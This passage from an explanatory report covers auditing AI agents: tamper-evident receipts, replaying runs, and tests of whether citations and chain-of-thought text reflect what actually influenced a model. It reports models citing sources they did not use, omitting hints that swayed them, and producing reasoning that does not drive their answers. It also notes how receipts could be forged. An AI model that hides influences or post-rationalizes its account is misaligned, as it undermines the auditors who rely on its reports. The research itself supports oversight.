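The answer-key check matters only in experiments. The other checks apply to any deployment, though a firm might skip the rerun because of its cost. The verifier also recomputes D_joint, which exposes a receipt assembled from valid parts of different receipts.

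### How many substitutions the receipts exposed

To test the design, Hu and colleagues started from valid receipts and tried ten kinds of substitution, 128 times each. The verifier detected 1,275 of the 1,280. They also tested simpler records against some of the same attacks:

| Records available | Moved claims detected | Moved evidence detected | Swaps between runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% |
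| Trace only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% |
| Citation and separate trace | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% |
| Citation and trace with a shared run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Joint receipt | 99.2% | 100.0% | 99.2% |

Keeping a citation and a separate trace exposed only 17.97% of moved claims. A shared run number is easy to add and exposes most swaps between runs, but it hardly helps expose moved claims because it doesn't identify which words in the answer the citation belongs to.

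A comparison of hashes should catch every change and never reject a valid receipt, yet the verifier had five misses and a false-rejection rate of 0.31%. Hu and colleagues don't explain either figure.

They also removed one property at a time. Each time, the verifier caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the attacks that the missing property was meant to stop, while detection of the other attacks stayed the same. Without the claim-emission check, for example, it caught 3.1% of swapped claims instead of 99.2%. So none of the seven checks can replace another, at least against attacks designed around the same seven properties.

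Each attack changed one association and left the rest of the receipt alone, as an accident or careless tampering might. But D_joint, like a hash chain, is computed without a secret key, so a determined forger could rewrite the whole receipt undetected unless an outsider held the original hash.

Receipts require little time and storage. On average, preparing one took 0.19 milliseconds and verifying it took 0.47 milliseconds. A receipt took up 1,876 bytes, compared with 11,243 bytes for a trace. Replaying the stored run took 1.31 milliseconds, while running the agent again took 16.88 seconds.

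### Replaying a stored run and running it again

A replay is fast because it only reloads the saved files and repeats the checks, without calling the model. A rerun makes the agent do the task again, and the agent may do it differently.

Rerunning the same prompt can produce different output even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable next token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to how servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Such differences can change which token is most probable, after which the rest of the run may diverge. Users can't control the batch size because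 it depends on how busy the server is.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on the same 100 synthetic financial cases to measure how much agents vary. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs on a case reached the most common decision for that case, but only 45% to 52% followed the most common path, meaning the same tools, arguments and results. The lowest possible score on either measure was 33%, because at least one of the three runs always counts as the most common.

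In three runs of one case, Claude called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate the problem to a person. But in the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found nothing. In the other two, it found an entry describing 50 earlier cases that had ended in escalation. An auditor who reran the agent and got the same decision could easily conclude that the decision in the first run was also based on that history.

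Hu and colleagues report much more consistent reruns. They kept the model, documents and tools fixed, and no version of their agent failed the rerun check in more than 15 of 7,650 runs. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so neither result is a general failure rate. Thinking Machines' explanation suggests that reruns on a busy commercial service would probably fail more often than Hu and colleagues found.

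Some systems avoid the problem by giving the agent's software the stored responses. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the program hashes each new request and looks for the same hash in the log. If it finds a match, it returns the recorded response. If a developer has edited the prompt, the hashes differ, and in the default mode the program calls the model instead.

Tool results also need to be stored and substituted during replay. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder of this kind on ten scenarios. The recorder never called a live model during replay, but only two of ten workloads with tools finished. It could substitute stored model responses but not stored tool results. A later version can substitute both for some tools, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili's technical report on *NovaFabric* (2026), which calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction."

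The original record may be accurate or false whether or not a rerun gives the same answer. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, recommends stating whether the rerun used live tools or frozen ones, which return stored responses, because a live database may have changed since the original run. With frozen tools, the agent may make a call that has no stored response.

### Valid receipts for unsupported claims

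Hu and colleagues also tested the verifier by altering 16 valid receipts in ten ways. Nine of the alterations were structural, such as a changed quotation, a wrong position or a reordered event, and the verifier rejected all 144 of the resulting receipts. The tenth left the structure intact but changed the claim to one that the source didn't support, while keeping enough words in common with the source to pass a simple test of support. The verifier accepted all 16 receipts with this alteration.

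The test requires at least half of the distinct words in the claim to appear in the source passage. Suppose the source reads "Harnby had 12,400 residents at the last census" and the agent writes "Harnby had 24,800 residents at the last census." The test splits 24,800 into two words at the comma. Seven of the claim's nine words appear in the source, so the claim passes even though the population is wrong.

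No hash could detect this error. If the agent wrote 24,800 and cited that passage, the receipt accurately records a false claim. The copied citation for the second agent's answer has the opposite fault, because the passage supports the claim but the receipt doesn't belong to the run. The two faults need separate verdicts because the wrong population means the answer should be corrected, while the copied citation means the records should be investigated.

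Hu and colleagues therefore report integrity and support separately. For support, they built a stricter rule, the conflict-aware guard. On top of the word-overlap test, it requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. It also rejects a claim if one of 23 listed pairs of conflicting words, such as "before" and "after", is split between the claim and the passage. Two people independently labelled 384 pairs of claims and passages, and a third settled their disagreements:

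| Rule for accepting a claim | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt is valid | 93.8% | 99.0% | 67.6% |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Conflict-aware guard | 7.3% | 85.4% | 88.7% |
| A language model's judgement | 12.0% | 88.5% | 88.3% |

A reader who took a valid receipt as proof of support would have accepted nearly all of the unsupported claims. The guard accepted far fewer. It also did fairly well on kinds of error its designers had excluded from development, such as unfamiliar names and converted units, where it accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims and had an F1 of 86.8%.

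However, the guard requires a single passage to pass every test, so it would wrongly reject the claim that Harnby has about 400 residents per square kilometre. The two search results don't contain the number 400, and the calculator's output doesn't contain the name Harnby. Conclusions that combine several sources therefore need a different check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a more flexible verifier, which retrieves the cited material and tries a mechanical check where possible. It also gives a model the claim and the source in a separate call, without the conversation that produced the claim.

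A verifier sometimes lacks the evidence to decide, so *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) uses three verdicts: pass, invalid and inconclusive. When Zhu and Chang withheld the private data behind 30 simulated sales, their verifier could still confirm that all 30 records existed, but it returned "inconclusive" on the economic results. That verdict is more useful than "invalid" because the auditor knows to ask for the missing data.

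### What the receipts take on trust

Hu and colleagues assume that the harness records tool calls and their results accurately. A harness that logs a false search result can still issue a valid receipt for it, so receipts don't remove the need for a second record outside the harness.

Someone also has to preserve the sources. Hu and colleagues' verifier reads a stored copy of the version the agent saw. Under *Pramana* (2026), a protocol for checking claims made by agents, the verifier fetches the source again and rejects the citation if the content's hash has changed. This avoids the need to keep a copy, but an honest citation fails as soon as the publisher updates the page. The protocol also doesn't prevent people from citing false content they have published themselves.

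The tests of the receipts were small and artificial. In the main test, Hu and colleagues used 128 HotpotQA records and took the title of the top-ranked document as both the agent's answer and the claim to verify. Every receipt was valid, although the title matched the answer key in only 7.8% of records. Others can use the published package to replay one complete example with two events, but they need data from outside the package to rebuild the results for all 128 records.

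Receipts also can't reveal runs the operator leaves out. A firm could run an agent ten times, discard nine bad answers and present a valid receipt for the tenth. To guard against this, Zhu and Chang had their software sign a list of all 30 planned sales before the first one began. When they withheld the final receipt for one sale, the verifier reported that it could not confirm the set was complete. The signed list protects only against leaving out listed runs, since an operator could still run other trials without listing them.

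## Did the agent use the evidence it cites?

A receipt can prove that the agent received the search result about Harnby's census before it gave the population as 12,400, and a reader can confirm that the result supports this figure. But the agent might have given the figure without relying on the result.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents and adds them to a model's input. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the statement.

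In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the page, or it may have already known the answer and then picked a page that agreed. In the second case, called post-rationalization, the cited source fits the answer but played no part in producing it. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

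### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After it answered, they took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked again. A bare phrase isn't evidence, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably matching words.

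Among the reruns in which the phrase came up again, the model cited the altered passage in 57% if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% if the model had cited it for something else, and in 12% if it was a random document.

The often-quoted figure of "up to 57%" is therefore the highest of three rates, from one model, in a test designed to provoke the error. It is not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, but the paper's abstract makes it easy to misread the figure this way, and *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats it as a general finding about current systems.

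The experiment also lacked a control run to show how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one and measured

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted).

Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. In one case, it correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

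The control made a large difference in one version of the test, where the words were planted in passages the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the planted words, the citation rate was 100%, because the passages had been selected for being cited. With the planted words, the model cited the passages somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look alarming without the control.

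In the main version, they planted the words in retrieved passages that the model had not cited. Here the control rate was zero, so the raw rates stand:

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
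| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the original model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, although the rate on QAMPARI was closer to one in eleven. The rate was much lower on web text, so a figure from one collection can't describe a model in general.

The other three columns show search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. This training did not make citations more faithful. The study would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, and the only statistically clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse on web text. This makes sense because none of the rewards depended on the citations. However, all the models received the same five passages and could not search, so the agents might behave differently when they choose their own sources.

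Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites the altered cartoon summary, because the summary contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the". They have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits. A moved citation also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read Ledger's name in the right article and then chosen a citation by matching words. The test does show that some citations follow the wording of a passage, which makes them weak evidence of where an answer came from.

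### Removing and replacing evidence

A more direct test is to take an observation away and see whether the answer changes. If the model's probabilities are available, the effect of removing observation i on a claim is

drop(i) = log P(claim | all observations) − log P(claim | all observations except i).

Suppose the model gives the claim "Harnby has 12,400 residents" a probability of 0.90 with the search result and 0.09 without it. The drop is log(0.90/0.09), or about 2.3. If the probability stays at 0.90 without the search result, the drop is zero.

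*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of measure to find the sources that led a model to a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a passage, the passage doesn't support the answer, but removing it should still change the answer. Testing each source separately takes one extra model run per source. ContextCite needs fewer runs because it removes random groups of sources and estimates each source's effect from the results. In one example, 32 such runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

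With an agent, the tester also has to decide what happens after the removal. The tester can leave the rest of the run as it was, as Yu and colleagues did when they filtered records for TRACE-BENCH. But if the first search result is deleted from the Harnby run, the number 12,400 still appears in the later call to the calculator. The tester can instead let the agent continue from the point of removal, but it may then search again and find the same figure elsewhere. Either way, the answer may stay the same even though the agent relied on the deleted result in the original run.

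A replacement test changes the observation instead, for example from 12,400 residents to 24,800. It needs only the new answer, not the probabilities. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied this test to six open models. They chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They then replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They attributed the claim to the passages if the model gave the false value, and to memory if it gave the original.

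By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of these claims still had a citation, about the same share as for claims based on the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of claims apart by checking for a citation.

These rates depend heavily on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model may well rely on a passage with a sensible date and reject the same passage when the date is absurd. Getting the original value back shows that the model's memory prevailed over a contradictory source, but not that the source played no part in the first answer. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, flagged the conflict in about a quarter of its records, giving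 both values and stating that the source seemed wrong.

Small editing mistakes can also affect the results. In an earlier version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

Removing evidence can also affect an agent's actions differently from replacing it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave three agents 43 simulated tasks in which an action, such as a refund, required certain facts. When they made one decisive record unavailable, the share of runs in which the agents acted fell by 37.2 to 45.2 percentage points, but the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. On the 22 tasks where they instead changed a record to rule the action out, the share fell by 54.5 to 70.0 points. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but these agents seem to have responded more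 to contradictory evidence than to missing evidence.

### When either source would be enough

Removal tests have a blind spot when two observations contain the same fact. Suppose the council's home page had loaded in the Harnby run and had also given the population as 12,400. Call the search result A and the home page B. Let v be 1 if the model gives the right population from a set of observations and 0 if it doesn't. If the model knows nothing about Harnby, then

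v(neither) = 0, v(A) = 1, v(B) = 1, v(A and B) = 1.

The model fails when both sources are removed, but removing only one changes nothing. For A, v(A and B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for B. A tester who removed each source separately would wrongly conclude that the answer needed neither.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this problem. It adds the observations one at a time, records how much each one improves the result, and averages over every possible order. If A comes first, A adds 1 and B adds 0. If B comes first, B adds 1 and A adds 0. The average for A is therefore

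φ(A) = ½ × (1 + 0) = ½,

and B also gets ½. *MeClear* (2026) proves the general case for items in an agent's memory: if r items are interchangeable, removing any one of them has no effect, while the Shapley value gives each 1/r of the total effect.

The next table compares this case with three others:

| Situation | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(A and B) | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing both | Shapley values of A and B |
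|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A contains the fact | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ and ½ |
| The model already knows the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Sometimes the answer needs both observations, for example when the question is about population density, A gives the population and B gives the area. The Shapley values are then the same as when either source alone is enough, so a tester also needs the removal results to tell the two cases apart. A value of ½ also doesn't show that the model read both pages, because the scores would be the same if it had read A and skipped B. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same four numbers to show that something can have a positive Shapley value while adding nothing that the alternatives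 lack.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because an exact calculation requires a result for every possible set of observations. Four observations have 16 sets, and 20 have more than a million. *AgentSHAP* (2025) reduces the computation by sampling only some of the sets, but it assigns credit to whole tools, such as a calculator, rather than to individual observations.

In the last row of the table, the model learned Harnby's population in training, so every score is zero even though the citation is correct.

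A model can know a fact and also read it in a source, so these zeros don't show that the model ignored its sources. Abbas and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared ways of detecting claims a model makes from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored only 0.54 to 0.67. The best method compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. They concluded that even this method measured what the model knew rather than what it used.

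A replacement test can help here. If both sources were changed to give 24,800 and the model repeated that number, it must have been reading at least one of them, even though removing them had no effect. This happened when models that knew about Laika named Albert II after reading Yang and colleagues' altered search results.

### What a null result shows

If removing an observation leaves the answer unchanged, the observation was not necessary for the answer, given everything else the model had. The agent may have ignored the observation, but it may also have had a second source, learned the fact in training, or found a substitute during the rerun. A tester can narrow down the explanation by removing all the overlapping sources together, replacing the fact instead of deleting it, or using invented facts that no model could have seen in training.

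*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs to find the parts of the model that affect its citations. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Seek Evidence*, got a misleading null result when testing an agent that examines chest X-rays. The agent can call a tool that selects a region of the image and estimates how likely the patient is to have a condition such as an enlarged heart. When Huang and colleagues masked the selected region and ran the tool again, its score didn't change because the tool had picked the next-best region.

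Huang and colleagues then tested the whole agent on the 77 cases where it had adopted the tool's evidence. When they masked the region in question, the agent's Brier score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. This score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the truth (0 or 1), so higher is worse. They take the increase as proof that the evidence influenced the agent's decisions.

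The result suggests this, but the paper reports no comparison with masking a random region in those 77 cases, and covering any part of an X-ray can hurt performance. In the paper's test of the tool alone, masking regions that human annotators had marked lowered its score by 0.133, while masking random regions lowered it by 0.084. The paper also describes the evidence score in this version of the agent as non-visual, so it is unclear how the masked region entered the decision.

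### Keeping the call without its result

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu et al., 2026) separated the effect of making a tool call from the effect of its result. It studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or measure them. In one example, an agent had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote code that only reloaded the photograph, then answered. A model without tools also got the answer right.

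Guo and colleagues edited the agents' runs in two ways before the final answer. In one version, they kept the call, including its code, and blanked out the result. In the other, they deleted the call and kept the result. They also ran the agents with an instruction not to use tools. The table shows how often each version matched the normal agent in being right or wrong on the same problem:

| Agent and task | No tools | Result only | Call only |
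|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, real-world images | 82.9% | 82.8% | 90.0% |
| DeepEyesV2, reading text | 90.7% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 83.3% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, mathematics and logic | 76.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |
| Thyme, real-world images | 92.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Thyme, reading text | 95.9% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Thyme, charts | 93.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Thyme, mathematics and logic | 84.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% |

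Removing DeepEyesV2's tool calls but keeping their results changed its behaviour more than keeping the calls and blanking the results. On one set of chart questions, it scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% with blank results and 80.2% with the calls deleted. Guo and colleagues attribute much of its behaviour to the format of the call. Alternatively, the code itself may help, since copying numbers from a chart into a program is already part of solving the problem. Thyme depended slightly more on the results, but it rarely called a tool on some tasks. The analysis of individual calls included only 16 chart problems for Thyme, compared with 7,499 for DeepEyesV2, so Thyme's small differences deserve little weight.

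The tools also added few correct answers. Of the problems the agents solved with tools, 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme were also solvable without them, either by the same agent or by a separately trained model that never used tools. Counting a success by either one makes the overlap larger, but comparing each agent with and without tools also shows little net gain. On problems where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, having tools turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.3% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%.

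An auditor reading a trace of these runs would see a tool call followed by a correct answer, and could easily take this as evidence that the tool had helped. These results may not extend to search agents, because a model can usually answer a question about a picture from the picture itself, but has to look up this morning's news.

### Does it matter, if the source supports the claim?

Someone who only wants to know Harnby's population might not care whether the agent read the census or remembered the number. If the census gives the figure as 12,400, the answer is well supported either way. People often look up a reference for something they already know, and that doesn't weaken the claim.

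This objection seems right for checking a single answer, because the census is evidence about Harnby regardless of what happened inside the model. If anything, a source that agrees with a model's independent memory gives slightly more reason to believe the claim. Abbas and colleagues disagree, arguing that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce.

The objection fails when someone uses past answers to predict new ones. Suppose an auditor checks an agent's answers about 100 towns and finds that the cited pages support all of them. If the agent reads its sources, it should give the new figures when a new census comes out. If it answers from memory, it may keep giving the old figures while citing the new census. The auditor can't tell from the 100 successful checks which to expect.

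Checking support again for each new answer should catch the outdated figures, but only if the verifier is good enough. Abbas and colleagues tested four models trained to judge whether one text implies another. None did better than chance at identifying the claims from memory, even though the altered passages no longer contained the values in those claims. The researchers attribute this to the method, because a model that answers from memory will cite a passage that agrees with it. That is a good explanation for unaltered passages, but a careful verifier should have noticed the wrong date in the altered ones, so this failure seems to lie with the verifiers.

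Whether an agent used its evidence also matters when a citation is supposed to explain a decision. A company told that its contract failed a review because of a particular clause will assume that the clause made the difference. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested this assumption with seven open models. They required the models to name the relevant legal authority in their reasoning text, which researchers can edit to test its influence. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and task.

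For contracts, Sadhu and colleagues kept the document the same and asked about a different obligation. When the correct verdict differed between the two obligations, the models changed their verdicts in only 50.0% to 66.7% of cases. There were just twelve such cases per model, so the exact rates are uncertain.

In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent in a court opinion with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in at most 21.7% of cases. This is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning, as they acknowledge, because the rest of the opinion may have contained enough to decide the question. As with Harnby's two sources, the model may have considered the name without needing it.

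## Does the agent's written reasoning fill the gap?

Many agents write out some steps before they call a tool or answer. If the harness stores this reasoning text, an auditor can read what looks like an explanation of every call. How much the auditor can learn from it depends on what "reasoning" means, because people use the word for three different things.

An agent's "reasoning" can mean three things. One is an argument that would justify the answer, such as dividing Harnby's population by its area to get the density. That argument is equally good whether or not any agent went through it. Another is the text the model writes. The third is the computation inside the model that produces the answer, which consists of arithmetic on a huge number of values and is very hard to interpret.

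*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that reasoning text can look like a complete account of what the model computed, even though the model learned to write it to help produce its output. The text's contents depend on what training rewarded, which may not include describing the computation accurately.

### One run, three lines of reasoning

At least three lines of reasoning could have led to the four calls in the Harnby run (two searches, a council page that failed to load, and a division):

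| Line of reasoning | Why open the council's page? | Answer if the first search had returned 24,800 | Answer if the page had loaded and given a density of 380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans from the start to divide population by area | To look for a newer population figure | 800 | 400 |
| The agent hopes to find the density ready-made and calculates only as a fallback | To look for the density | 800 | 380 |
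| The model remembers a density of 400 and wants sources for it | To find a page to cite | 400 | 400 |

The calls, their order and the final answer are the same in all three cases, so a reader can't infer the reasoning from them. The cases differ only in what the agent would have done if something had gone differently, and a trace records only what happened. The justifying argument doesn't distinguish the cases either, since dividing 12,400 by 31 supports the answer in all three.

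Reasoning text could show whether a model remembered the figure, if the text were reliable. But a model that remembered it could still write that it needed the population and the area, because a sensible explanation of the task would start that way. Researchers therefore have to test how well reasoning text matches what influenced the answer.

### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that could influence the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who added biases to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The biases changed the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning.

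Those models came before today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. Young reports that when a hint influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete.

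Young then ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the hints added text to the question, and the sixth only reordered the options. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence. This happened 10,276 times with the five text hints. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

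A second method of scoring first searched the text for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the judge model | Acknowledged, according to the word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
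| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor hint. The word search accepted any mention of an expert's view, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A text that mentions the professor and then presents an unrelated argument could therefore pass the word search and fail with the judge. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. So even one model has no single disclosure rate. Young ran each question only once per condition, so some of the switched answers may have changed by chance.

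Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But the prompt told them to select exactly one option, so they may just have kept their answers short. Either way, an auditor would learn far more about the hints from the reasoning than from the answers alone.

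An agent is supposed to use search results, unlike hints about exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that disclosure varies with how a cue reaches the model. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents treat useful search results the same way, their reasoning text will often omit the evidence that mattered most, but a study of puzzles can't show whether they do.

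*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues against hint tests in general, because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to look for arguments for that answer, and the arguments it writes down then lead it to choose that answer. The text omits the original cause, but the written steps still produced the answer. This objection seems right, because hint tests measure whether the text is complete and don't show whether its steps affect the answer.

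Measurements on the latest models come mostly from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the three leading companies had published by mid-October 2026. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less faithful than an earlier model's in some situations. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically. Because the companies test faithfulness in different ways, nobody can use these results to rank their models.

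### Editing a step and running the agent again

To find out whether the steps matter, a tester can change one and see whether the answer changes too. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, did this with an agent based on GPT-4o. A program reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step, and the agent continued from there. A second model then rated the similarity S between the original answer a and the new answer a\*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sensitivity of the answer to the step is

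φ = 1 − S(a, a\*).

If the answer stays the same, S is close to 1 and φ is close to 0. Khanzadeh counted a violation when a substantial change to the step left the answer nearly the same:

| Type of question | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans were causing climate change. The agent still gave almost the same answer as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that in such cases the model already has the answer and the reasoning text is a performance.

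The results don't prove that the agents ignored their written reasoning, because the agents often noticed the planted contradiction in a later step and corrected it. An agent that does this can reach its original answer while still relying on what it wrote. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to count the runs in which the agent wrote no correction and still gave the original answer.

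The size of the experiment is also unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its overall violation rate of 76.7% comes from 30 traces. The rates in the table can't come from the same 30, because 92% in one category and 96% in another would require at least 35 traces. The contrast between mathematics and the other two categories is large enough to be interesting, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

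### Does the tool call follow the written result?

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of judging similarity by using tasks in which the intermediate result fully determines the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry student's answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. Suppose the checklist has three items worth 3, 3 and 2 points, and the model marks only the first two as met, for a grade of 6. The researchers then change the second item to "not met" and ask for the grade again. A model that relies on its checklist should now give 3, while one that grades the student's answer directly may stay at 6.

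They first measured how often a model's original answer followed from its own checklist, then how often its answers followed both before and after the edit. On three of the four tasks, the second figure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average. The results for some of the larger models show where the difference was greatest:

| Task and model | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after |
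|---|---|---|
| Grading, Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 64% |
| Grading, Qwen3-235B | 83% | 70% |
| Predicting a program's output, Llama-3.1 70B | 60% | 43% |
| Predicting a program's output, Qwen-3 32B | 66% | 24% |
| Predicting a program's output, Qwen3-235B | 74% | 16% |

In the programming task, the intermediate result was a list of the values each variable takes as the program runs. Qwen3-235B usually gave an output that matched its list, but it rarely changed the output when the list changed. Somov and colleagues think that the stronger models skipped the list and worked out the output from the program itself. An auditor who compared the list with the output would have found them consistent and wrongly concluded that the model had used the list to get the output.

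Some of the inconsistency may be reasonable, because the edited checklist contradicts the student's answer, which the model can still see, and the standard prompt includes no warning that the checklist may have been edited. With an instruction to treat the checklist as the most reliable source, Qwen-3 8B's score rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on a fact-checking task, so the missing instruction can't explain all of the inconsistency.

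The researchers then moved the last step to a tool: instead of adding up the points itself, the model passed its checklist to a program that did. After editing the checklist, they checked whether the model's call contained the edited version or the original. For most combinations of model and task, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points, although the smallest models sometimes struggled to write a correct call.

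This is useful for anyone designing an agent that others must audit. If the agent passes its intermediate result to a program, the trace shows the input, and anyone can confirm that the output follows from it. In the Harnby run, the calculator call shows that 12,400 divided by 31 is 400, whatever the model wrote beforehand. However, the experiment counted the tool's output as the model's decision, so it didn't test whether a model would report that output. It also started from the finished checklist, so it can't explain how the model filled it in. All twelve models were open-weight, and the Qwen models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

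### Reading traces for scientific habits

Reasoning text can also show whether an agent approached a problem sensibly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on tasks from eight scientific domains. In one task, an agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and watching for colour changes.

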